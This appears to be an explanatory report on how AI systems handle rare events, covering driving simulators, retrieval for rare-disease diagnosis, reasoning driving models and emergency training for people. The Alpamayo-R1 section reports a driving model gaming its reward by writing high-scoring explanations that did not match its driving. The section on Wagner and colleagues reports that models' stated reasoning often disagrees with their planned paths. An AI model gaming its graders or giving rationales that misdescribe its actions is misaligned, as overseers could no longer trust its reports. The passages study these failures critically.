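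*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that driving software trained among hostile vehicles did better than software trained among vehicles that follow fixed rules. But constant hostility may make a car too cautious. If every tenth vehicle in training swerves at the car, it may learn to brake whenever another vehicle comes near, which drivers behind it won't expect. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) therefore proposes adding disturbances only at the few moments when they could cause a crash.

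Feng and colleagues also addressed the safety of the cars themselves in *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (2026), which *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) cites. Whatever the training method, the car learns to deal with simulated drivers, so the benefit on the road depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

### The Waymo World Model

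The simulators described so far mostly rearrange ordinary traffic. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which can generate whole scenes its cars have never encountered and simulate how they would develop. Waymo built it on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and the output of lidar, which measures distances with lasers.

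Engineers can change how the simulated Waymo car drives to see what would have happened if it had acted differently. They can rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected there.

Waymo's announcement included simulated scenes of a tornado, a raging fire, snow on a tropical street, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a company's own driving data are limited to what its fleet has experienced, whereas Genie 3 can draw on other people's videos. But ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the model has to infer the lidar readings for a tornado from what it has learned about other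 scenes.

Waymo says the model prepares its cars for rare events and provides a more rigorous safety benchmark. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. The pictures show that the model can generate unusual scenes, but not that practising in those scenes has prevented any mistakes.

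Another scene showed a suburban cul-de-sac under still floodwater, with furniture floating in it. About two months later, a Waymo car drove into a flood in San Antonio. So Waymo had thought of floods before the accident and could simulate at least their appearance. The announcement doesn't say whether Waymo had used flooded scenes to train its driving software, or how well the software did in them, so the accident doesn't prove that training in simulation failed.

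The two floods were also very different. The one in Texas was moving water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, and the car detected it but only slowed down. A realistic picture of water would mostly have tested whether the car could detect a flood. To expose the wrong decision, the simulation would have needed a faster road and a rule that counted driving into deep water as a failure.

Floods were still a problem in November 2026, when Waymo paused service in San Francisco during a storm. Several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

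### What a simulator leaves out

The main objection to relying on simulation is that a simulator contains only the hazards that its builders or its training data suggest, and it may get those wrong in the situations that matter most. Researchers can compare simulated drivers with real ones on common behaviour, such as how often they change lanes or brake hard, but they have far fewer crashes to compare. Liu and Feng warn that even a small absolute error matters when events are rare. If a dangerous move has a probability of one in a million, an error of one in a million can make it happen twice as often in the simulation, or never.

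Some developers respond that they don't have to list every hazard in advance. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that uses the same adversarial-traffic technique as the 2023 study. Its virtual vehicles react to the car under test and can produce several improbable events in sequence. Its developers report that dangers nobody had specified emerge during testing, and that different cars have different weaknesses.

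Simulation works well for rare combinations of things the simulator already contains. It doesn't help with a traffic break if the simulator has no patrol cars, or none that weave to hold traffic back. Waymo's video-trained model may contain many more kinds of objects and events, but engineers who generate a scene from a description still have to think of it first. Using dashcam videos avoids that problem, but only for events that someone has filmed.

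A simulator can also mislead developers about hazards it does include. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses failures that happen in reality, from false alarms, when it shows failures that don't. False confidence is the more serious error for rare dangers because a missed failure can reach the road, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

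One review covered 235 studies that measured the gap between simulated and real driving or tried to reduce it. Of these, 132 compared simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions. Only 61 measured more than one of the following: what the sensors detect, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and how safe the outcome is. Camera perception was studied in 56, but only 13 examined whether simulated crash scenarios were valid. According to the review, making a simulator more realistic in one respect doesn't show that a car would pass or fail the same tests in reality. For example, more lifelike images may make no difference to whether the car stops in time.

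In a smaller experiment, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran hundreds of tests with a small robot car on indoor tracks to find out where the gap between simulation and reality comes from (*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). They compared full simulation, a real car that received simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual obstacles added to its real sensor data, and fully real driving.

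Full simulation understated how much real driving varies. Using a real car made the steering and braking more realistic, but errors in the simulated sensor data caused more of the differences in behaviour than the steering and braking did. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to reality and best reproduced real failures. These results come from a small car in a robotics lab, so they don't establish how large the gap between simulation and reality would be for a Waymo on a freeway. They do suggest that developers should keep real sensor data in their tests where they can, although nobody can record sensor data of a danger that has never happened.

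Past accidents provide a more direct check. Waymo could run its April software in a simulation of the San Antonio road and see whether the car again slowed for the water without stopping. If the car stopped safely in the simulation, the simulator would be giving false confidence about floods. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese opinion column on why world models struggle with roadworks, similarly argues that companies should focus on turning real failures into new tests and training scenes, instead of showing how many rare scenes they can generate.

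## Does looking up knowledge at the time of use make up for scarce training data?

Looking things up helps most when someone has already written down the answer and the system has time to find it. Both conditions often hold for rare diseases but seldom for emergencies on the road. In one large test, a language model ranked the right rare disease first 57% of the time when it could search medical databases and past cases, compared with 27% on its own. But a system can miss the disease if it starts its search from the wrong signs, and it may give the right evidence too little weight even when it finds it.

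Developers use generated data and simulation to try to teach a model about rare cases before anyone uses it. Retrieval instead keeps the knowledge outside the model and fetches it when a question comes up.

### Why models forget facts they have seen once

Each training example changes a model's parameters only slightly. A fact in thousands of documents gets thousands of small updates in the same direction, while a fact in one document gets very few, and later training can partly undo them.

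In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, it did worse on the questions those documents covered. Giving a model relevant text along with the question made its accuracy depend less on the number of such documents in its training data.

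Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some errors would remain even if models remembered everything in their training data. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that has never seen it can only guess, and nearly every guess is wrong. By the Good–Turing estimate, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of birthday questions will be about birthdays the model has never seen, so a model that always answers should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong.

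The argument depends on four assumptions: the facts follow no pattern, questions come in the same proportions as the training data, the model's probabilities are roughly accurate, and the model doesn't say "I don't know". The first is only partly true of medicine. A model that has learned what cortisol does might work out some signs of Addison's disease, but it can't work out which gene causes a newly described syndrome. Saying "I don't know" would avoid a wrong answer about the gene, but the patient would still have no diagnosis.

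### Searching for a rare disease, step by step

In *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepRare, a retrieval system for rare diseases, on 6,563 cases. One of their examples is a patient with weak muscles, delayed development, and methylmalonic acid and too much ammonia in the blood.

A language model extracts the signs from the patient's notes. The software then matches each sign to the closest term in the Human Phenotype Ontology and discards any without a close enough match.

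The system then searches the web, PubMed and reference databases such as Orphanet for those signs, usually taking the top five pages from each source. A smaller model summarises the pages and throws out irrelevant ones. The system also searches a bank of 67,795 past cases. It picks the 50 patients with the most similar signs, then re-ranks them using a model trained on medical searches. Two older diagnostic programs add suggestions.

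A central language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, reads the results and drafts a list of candidate diseases. If the patient's DNA has been sequenced, Exomiser ranks the genetic variants and the central model revises its list.

Finally, the system looks up each candidate and checks its description against the patient. If it rules out every candidate, it starts again with a wider search. In the example, its top candidate was a form of methylmalonic acidemia that responds to vitamin B12, and it cited a similar past case, an Orphanet page, and an entry in a catalogue of genetic disorders.

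### How much DeepRare's search added

The table gives Recall@1 for DeepRare and for the main alternative in each test. The two hospitals are in China.

| Test | DeepRare | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Seven public collections, signs only | 57.2% | 33.4% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning) |
| 975 patients at Xinhua Hospital, signs only | 58% | 42.4% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| 163 patients at Xinhua, signs only | 64.4% | 54.6% (five physicians) |
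| 168 patients at Xinhua, signs and DNA | 69.1% | 55.9% (Exomiser) |
| 162 patients at Hunan Children's Hospital, signs and DNA | 63.6% | 58.0% (Exomiser) |

The choice of central model made little difference to DeepRare's results. On five of the public collections, GPT-4o rose from 26% on its own to 55% inside DeepRare, and DeepSeek-V3 rose from 27% to 57%. Web access alone doesn't explain the gain, because a DeepSeek model with an ordinary web search averaged about 26% across the seven collections, no better than DeepSeek-V3 without web search. The medical databases, past cases and final check probably account for most of the improvement.

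The public results may be too high because many of the test cases come from published reports. Zhao and colleagues removed identical cases from the case bank, but the system may still be able to find the original reports on the web. On the Xinhua records, which were private, DeepRare's advantage over DeepSeek-V3 was about 16 points instead of 30. Even there, DeepRare drew on 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital, which a clinic elsewhere wouldn't have.

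The five physicians each had at least ten years' experience with rare diseases. They could use search engines but not AI, and they saw only the list of signs that DeepRare received. They couldn't examine the patient or ask questions, so the result doesn't show that DeepRare would do better in a clinic. DeepRare also included the right disease in its top five more often (78.5% against 65.6%), but the physicians had been told to list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident.

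DNA data improved DeepRare's score by about 30 points at both hospitals. Its lead over Exomiser at Hunan came from only nine patients, and DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) puts the evidence for DeepRare in the second-lowest of four tiers, which covers early evaluations that don't measure effects on patients.

### Training on rare diseases or looking them up

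RareSeek-R1 combines extra training on rare diseases with looking up knowledge at the time of use. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 149,000 texts on rare diseases, a third of them hospital records, and then on 17,477 worked diagnoses. They then connected it to a knowledge graph, a database of links between gene variants, genes, signs and diseases. The system can follow these links from a patient's signs to a disease that hardly appears in its training data.

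With the graph, RareSeek-R1 reached a Recall@1 of 41.4% on the Phenopacket Store, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Exomiser scored 35.5%, and models without retrieval scored well below RareSeek-R1. The graph draws partly on the Human Phenotype Ontology, as Exomiser does, so much of the gain may come from knowledge that specialists had already organised, perhaps from some of the same published cases.

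*Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between training and retrieval. Its method, MINT, starts with a model trained on patients' faces and notes. For each patient, that model lists ten likely diseases and ten unlikely ones, and a small language model learns to prefer the likely ones. The retrieval baseline instead searches descriptions of diseases and their signs when it receives a case.

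The researchers tested both on notes that software had written from coded patient records.

| Method | Diseases in MINT's training set: ranked first | In top ten | Other diseases: ranked first | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 47.6% | 66.9% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Retrieval baseline | 26.5% | 30.1% | 13.8% | 24.2% |

MINT did much better on the 72 diseases it had trained on, and retrieval did better on the 396 others. Of those others, 377 appeared in neither of MINT's lists, so training had pushed the model towards other diseases. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that ordinary fine-tuning often makes models worse on patients unlike those in the training data. The paper describes a model trained to search instead, and attributes much of its success on rare diseases to the similar cases it retrieved.

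Even with retrieval, the small model missed most of the unfamiliar diseases, and it did far worse on another of Wang and colleagues' tests. On that test, it ranked the right disease in its top ten for only 6.5% of patients with retrieval, compared with 5.2% without it. Many of those patients' records listed only a few signs, so the search had little information to use.

### Where retrieval fails

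Sometimes nothing has been published for a retrieval system to find. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers discover 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year. A retrieval system can use a new description as soon as someone publishes it, without retraining, but the first patients appear before anyone has described the disease.

In other cases the description exists, but the search starts from the wrong signs. Yang and colleagues tested this with Exomiser on patients whose records contained more than four signs typical of their disease. When Exomiser received every sign that software had extracted, it put the right disease in its top five for 13% of patients. When it received only the typical signs, it did so for 43%. The researchers needed the diagnosis to know which signs to keep, so a clinic couldn't do the same for an undiagnosed patient.

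Extraction can also leave out useful evidence. RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first for 68.4% of patients when given full hospital records, but for only 19.2% when given the extracted signs. The full records included family history, test results and responses to treatment. Some may also have included information that nearly identified the disease, such as a genetic finding.

Singh (2026), in *NSIDDx*, analysed a retrieval pipeline's failures on 750 published reports of uncommon cases. In 26 cases, the software had turned a negative statement in the report into a positive finding. It entered a patient who was not coughing up blood into the search as someone who was, and it changed "no pain" to an inability to feel pain.

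In one case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the language model ranked the right diagnosis first but the database score put it last. The software had recorded seven symptoms as absent, six of them without support from the report. When a researcher deleted those six entries and added an enlarged spleen, which a scan had implied, sarcoidosis rose to first place. This is a single chosen example, and the researcher who corrected it was not one of the patient's doctors.

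The rare-disease search added little in Singh's test. In a random sample of 500 cases, the language model's five suggestions included something close in meaning to the right diagnosis in 75.2%. Adding the search raised this to 78.4%, or 16 more cases. The search's confidence was only slightly higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones, so a doctor couldn't use it to decide which suggestions to ignore.

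Even the 75.2% is doubtful, because software judged matches by whether two disease names were close in meaning. Only 6.6% of cases matched exactly. The true figure is probably between the two, since one disease can have several names, but no doctor checked the matches. The pipeline also used a small model on an ordinary computer, so a larger system might do better.

A system can also find the right disease and then rank it too low. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* (Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan, 2026) describes a system that combines three ways of ranking 1,727 diseases. One, a simple classifier based on the words in a case report, had the right disease in its top ten for 63% of test cases. After the researchers merged its ranking with those of two search methods and re-ranked the results, the figure fell to 55%. So in at least one case in 13, the right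 disease was in the classifier's top ten but not in the final one. However, the classifier learned from past cases, so it couldn't replace the search methods for diseases that had none.

Better searching alone would probably not have fixed most of DeepRare's failures. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which it had left the right disease out of its top five. In 41% it had weighed the signs badly, for example by giving a vague blood test result more weight than a much more specific one. In 38.5% it had chosen a disease that looks almost the same as the right one, which often takes a genetic test to rule out. Factual errors and misuse of the retrieved evidence accounted for only 2.5% each.

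### Why a car gains less from looking things up

Singh's pipeline typically took 88 seconds per case. That hardly matters to a patient who has waited years for a diagnosis, but a car at 40 miles per hour travels almost a mile in that time. Faster computers would shorten the wait, but looking up knowledge would still help less with driving than with diagnosis.

A doctor's notes are already in words similar to those specialists have used to describe thousands of diseases. A car has to interpret what its sensors detect before it can search for written advice, and that interpretation is often the hard part. The Utah Highway Patrol's instruction not to pass during a traffic break is easy to look up, but only for someone who already recognises that a weaving patrol car means a traffic break. Driving also leaves less time to check a suggestion, because a steering decision takes effect at once, whereas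 a doctor can order a test before acting.

A map lets a car look up some information in advance. It can store the location of a school entrance, a confusing junction or a road that floods, so the car can slow down or take another route before its sensors detect anything. Cars can also update the map for one another. If the first Waymo to enter a closed construction zone in Phoenix had reported the closure, the company might have kept the next four out. But that car hadn't recognised the closure signs, so someone else would have had to notice the mistake. A map also can't show a traffic break that began a minute ago unless the police or another car has reported it.

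A car could also compare what it detects with stored scenes and copy what a good driver did in the closest match. This can be much faster than DeepRare's search because the computer compares lists of numbers instead of reading documents. But two scenes can look alike and require opposite actions. Most recordings of a patrol car beside an open lane probably show drivers passing it safely, so during a traffic break, the closest match could lead the car to pass.

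Stored scenes may be more useful to engineers than to a moving car. Engineers can search a fleet's recordings for the few traffic breaks its cars have encountered, check each one by hand, and add them to the training data or the tests for the next software release.

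## Does explicit reasoning help in situations a model has not seen?

Reasoning models have become far better at unfamiliar games, but there is little evidence so far that writing out reasoning improves automated driving in rare situations. In a test on real driving scenes, models often stated a sensible action and then planned a different one. The benefit has been clearer when models train on explanations of good driving than when they write explanations while driving. In medicine, models often reason well about the evidence they have but fail to ask for the test that would settle the diagnosis.

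A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. The argument for using one in rare situations is that many such situations combine familiar parts in new ways. A model may have seen no examples of a traffic break in training, but it may know that patrol cars don't weave across a freeway by accident, that weaving stops other drivers from passing, and that officers usually hold traffic back because of a danger ahead. From these facts it could work out that it should stay behind the patrol car.

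For this to work, the model has to notice the weaving, know the relevant facts, draw the right conclusion and turn it into steering and braking in time. An error at any step can spoil the result, so a model can reason correctly and still drive badly.

### A steep rise on unfamiliar games

The strongest general evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. The best AI models scored under 1% when the games were released and well over 50% later in 2026.

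A rise this steep makes it hard to argue that AI models can only repeat what they have seen. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from written reasoning, because the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. Developers may also have trained the newer models on similar games.

Players in the games can also make a move, see what changes and revise their guess about the rules, which emergencies often don't allow. Wasted moves lower the score but do no damage. A car can't safely find out what a patrol car's weaving means by trying to pass it.

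### How Alpamayo-R1 reasons about driving

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path. A language model processes two seconds of video from two front cameras and writes about 40 tokens, or pieces of words. It might write that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network, the trajectory decoder, then refines random numbers into a path in a few steps. The path consists of an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over about six seconds. The decoder can use both the explanation and the images.

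NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with explanations of what the human driver did. For each segment, people or software found the moment just before the driver reacted and chose the driver's decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list. They then named only causes that were visible by that moment. This was meant to exclude vague remarks about sunny weather and causes that appeared only later in the video.

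The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model made several attempts at the same scene, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A separate reasoning model graded each explanation from 0 to 5. A set of rules checked whether the planned path matched the explanation, and a third reward favoured paths that were smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

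| Rewards used | Explanation grade | Path matches explanation | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Explanation and match | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good explanations improved the explanations but made them match the model's driving path less well. The model had learned to write explanations that scored well without driving accordingly. Adding a reward for matching the two raised the match rate to 85% and made the paths more accurate.

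To test whether reasoning helps, NVIDIA trained two versions of its model on the same clips, one with explanations and one without. Adding explanations reduced the average path error on difficult scenes from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, or about 12%, and on ordinary scenes by about 5%. Both figures are based on only the best of six predicted paths, while a real car has to choose one.

In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the reasoning version left the road in 11% of cases instead of 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. The average distance between events where the car was at fault barely changed. These results are encouraging, but NVIDIA ran all the tests itself, mostly on its own data, so they need independent confirmation.

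### When the action doesn't follow the reasoning

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They introduced KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 nine-second driving scenes from south-west Germany. The scenes include accidents, road closures, roadworks, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 kilometres per hour. Some, such as night driving, are rare only in the standard datasets.

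The researchers used 400 of the scenes for testing and scored each planned path from 0 to 10. A path like the expert driver's scores up to 10, one at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the route instruction up to 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. Three standard driving models averaged between 2.7 and 3.5. The best reasoning models, NVIDIA's later Alpamayo 2 and Alpamayo 1.5, averaged 5.1 and 4.7. But AutoVLA, another reasoning model, averaged 3.1, below two of the three standard models.

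The researchers then compared the explanations ten reasoning models wrote with the paths the models planned. Software extracted the steering and acceleration described in each explanation, for the first three seconds and for the next two, and compared these four actions with the planned path. At least one action disagreed with the path in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. Asking the general-purpose models to reason in Spanish or Chinese made little difference.

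This measure is strict. If each action matched 84% of the time, independently of the others, all four would match in only half the scenes. All four of Alpamayo 2's actions matched in 14% of scenes, but 56% of its individual actions matched. Even 56% is poor for a system whose explanation is supposed to guide its driving.

To find out which was better, the researchers fed the stated actions into a simple model of how a car moves and scored the resulting path. The table shows eight of the ten models, and its last column leaves out ties.

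| Model | All four actions match | Score of planned path | Score of path from stated actions | Stated actions scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
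| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |

For eight of the ten models, following the stated actions gave a better path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models plan well but are bad at turning their plans into paths. If so, more examples of rare scenes may not be the best way to improve them. Waymo's flood accident in San Antonio involved a similar gap between detecting and acting, although nothing suggests that the car used written reasoning.

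The comparison probably overstates how good the reasoning is. The researchers had tuned their simple car model on 500 other scenes from the same collection, whereas the AI models had no training on that collection. Some of the general-purpose models also struggled to write a path as a list of coordinates, and Molmo2-ER often copied the car's past path, so almost any sensible way of producing a smooth path would have done better. Most of the improved paths were still not good, scoring around 4.

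The two Alpamayo models were the exception. They planned the best paths and would have done worse by following their own explanations, so their explanations seem to be weaker than their planning.

### What happens without the reasoning

Wagner and colleagues also removed the reasoning from four driving models. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.10 without it and 5.06 with it. Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA also did slightly better without it, and OneVL did slightly worse. In a second test, the researchers made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense by greatly increasing the randomness of their word choice. The match between words and actions fell sharply, but the quality of the paths fell much less.

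The decoder can ignore the text because it also has the images, so the text Alpamayo 2 writes while driving can't be the reason it did better than the standard models. Its advantage must come from something else, such as more training data, a larger network or what it learned from explanations during training.

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on explanations improves a driving model's planning. They collected 20,000 clips of difficult driving in US cities and added explanations of where things were, why the driver acted and what the risks of other actions were. They then trained versions of one model on the same clips, with and without the explanations. When tested without writing any reasoning, the version trained without explanations scored 65.0 out of 100 for planning, and the version trained with all three kinds scored 73.1.

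Another version wrote out its decision and reasons during the test and used them to plan its path. It scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a version with the same kind of training that wrote nothing. Explanations therefore seem to be useful in training, because they direct a model's attention to what matters in a scene, but writing them out adds little once the model has learned this.

The same study gives reason to doubt that reasoning can replace examples. Alpamayo 1.5, which had no training on these clips, scored 50.5. UniAD, an older model without written reasoning, scored 55.7 after training on them. The comparison is imperfect because the cars had different cameras and half the score was based partly on how closely a model matched the human driver. But general-purpose models also did badly at judging whether a different action would have been safe. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38% of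 these questions right, while three much smaller models got 82% to 83% after training on the dataset. Some of that gain may come from learning what the annotators counted as safe.

A different design makes the driving network depend more on the reasoning. In *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one model reasons about the scene and writes a detailed instruction, such as to slow down quickly and move slightly right. A second model receives this instruction in place of the usual route command and plans the path. In a driving simulator, the system beat the best earlier methods by 4.8 points overall and by 8.0 points on 11 kinds of rare scene. The larger gain on rare scenes is consistent with reasoning helping most there. But the system also had more detailed training labels than the earlier methods, and a simulator's accidents and roadworks are simpler than real ones.

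### Sound reasoning from missing evidence

In all these driving tests, the model received its evidence automatically, but a doctor has to decide what information to ask for. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 language models on this skill in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They wrote 20 complex cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds, from the first visit to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time until it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

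The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the average was 56%. In the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the third, which included the genetic tests that determine treatment, they obtained only 26%. Several models asked for one or two items and then answered.

Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models may be better at both, so this doesn't prove that asking more questions would have raised a given model's score. But reasoning can't recover the result of a test that nobody ordered.

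The models also tended to keep their first answers. When the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, it was still not fully right by the third round in 66% of cases. This resembles the MedEinst result, in which models often kept a familiar diagnosis after the deciding evidence had changed. But part of the 66% comes from the scoring, because the third round required a much more specific diagnosis. A model that correctly said "leukemia" but left out the genetic subtype counted as not fully right. The newest models were much better at correcting themselves, with Claude Opus 4.6 correcting seven of its eight early errors.

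The written reasoning gave little warning of these failures. An AI grader rated 91% of the explanations from 17 models as high quality and found reasoning errors in only 9%. The paper's summary reports no link between explanation quality and accuracy, but its results show a moderate correlation of 0.56. The grader judged each explanation against the information the model had at the time and didn't count missing tests as reasoning errors, so an explanation could get full marks while ignoring the most important question.

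DeepRare looks up medical knowledge while reasoning, but this doesn't supply a patient's missing test result. A model also has to detect when it lacks information about the case. Waymo's software did this part correctly in Austin when it sent a remote assistant a question about the school bus.

### How much time is there to reason?

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to process a scene, including 70 to write the explanation. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.8 metres in 99 milliseconds, so the delay is acceptable. NVIDIA kept the delay this short by limiting the explanation to about 40 tokens and using a powerful graphics processor. At the same writing speed, an explanation ten times as long would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel about 12 metres.

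In Huang and colleagues' test, writing out the reasoning raised the time per decision from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds without improving planning. A car at 40 miles per hour travels 27 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. Shorter reasoning can work better, however. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to point to the few things in a picture that matter, at most five, and reason only about those. Across eight models, this saved an average of 0.32 seconds per frame and made the predicted paths more accurate.

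How long a car can reason before acting depends on the emergency. In a traffic break, a car that stays behind the patrol car can safely think for several seconds, but if a child runs into the road, it has no time to write out its reasoning. NVIDIA suggests that future models could reason only when a scene is dangerous or unclear, which would save time on ordinary roads. But the model would have to recognise quickly that a scene is unusual, and a traffic break can look like ordinary slow traffic.

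### Can a written rationale explain an action?

Wagner and colleagues argue that written reasoning is more trustworthy than people assume, because it usually describes a better action than the one the model takes. That may help engineers see what a model is capable of, but it doesn't help an investigator find out why a car drove into a closed lane. If the model wrote "slow down and move left" and the car kept going straight, the written reasoning is a poor account of what happened.

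Even an explanation that matches the action may not have caused it. NVIDIA's reward for matching is the same whether the decoder follows the text or the language model has learned to describe what the decoder was going to do anyway. The training data has a similar weakness, because many of the explanations in both NVIDIA's and Huang and colleagues' datasets came from AI models that had access to the driver's later movements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels explain the observed decision and don't recover what the driver intended.

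Developers could treat a mismatch between what a model says and what it does as a warning, but current models would trigger that warning in at least half of difficult scenes. Developers could also build the car's path directly from the model's stated actions, as Wagner and colleagues did. The text would then describe mostly accurately what the car was doing, but the stated reasons could still be wrong, and the best driving models would drive slightly worse.

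Engineers can check a stated reason more directly by changing the scene and running the model again. If the model's output states that the car is staying back because of a patrol car, they can remove the patrol car from the recording. If the planned path stays the same, the patrol car was probably not the reason.

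## How are pilots, doctors and plant operators prepared for rare emergencies?

Most pilots, surgeons and plant operators never face the worst emergency their job could involve. Simulator drills, checklists and fixed team roles substitute for experience, but they work best when someone recognises what has gone wrong. In one test, pilots handled rehearsed emergencies correctly but often struggled when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. Varied drills seem to help, and nuclear plants have procedures that work even when operators can't identify the accident. Both ideas look useful for AI, but licensing a system on a few test scenarios looks much riskier.

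### Borrowed experience

Fatal airline accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to about 0.14 per million in recent years, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025). At the recent rate, a pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career has about a 1 in 500 chance of being in a fatal accident. The paper credits training for the improvement, though aircraft and engines also became far more reliable.

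Airlines make up for pilots' lack of experience with emergencies by sending them back to a simulator at regular intervals, where they can practise more engine failures in an afternoon than most pilots meet in a career. In AOPA's *Turbine training LOC-I prevention*, an airline pilot describes how hard it is to fit everyone in on a nine-month cycle. These sessions have traditionally covered engine failures during take-off, approaches on one engine, and wind shear, a sudden change in the wind.

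Checklists pass on other people's experience. Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding during surgery are fairly common in large hospitals but rare for any one doctor or nurse, according to a summary of Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013), *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*. The researchers put 17 operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals through simulated crises, including a severe allergic reaction and an air bubble in the bloodstream, according to NEJM Clinician. Each team had written checklists for half of its crises and worked from memory for the rest.

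The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with the checklists. After adjusting for hospital, scenario, learning and fatigue, the checklists cut the risk of missing a step by about 72%. But the trial measured whether teams followed the right steps, not whether patients survived. It also provides little evidence about crises that aren't on any list, or that the team mistakes for something else.

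### Two flights

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It had climbed to only about 3,000 feet. The captain called out the failure, switched on the engine ignition, said "my aircraft" and took over the flying, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The first officer began the first of three parts of the checklist for losing both engines.

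The checklist didn't fit the situation. The plane was too slow for the best chance of restarting the engines, and both pilots realised they were too low to gain the speed by diving. The captain landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people got out, five of them with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*.

The NTSB (2010) named training for dual-engine failure and ditching as a safety issue and recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. The crew's success is therefore poor evidence that drills and checklists had prepared them for this emergency. The division of roles probably helped more, because one pilot could concentrate on flying while the other looked for a way to restart the engines. They also had daylight and a wide river within reach.

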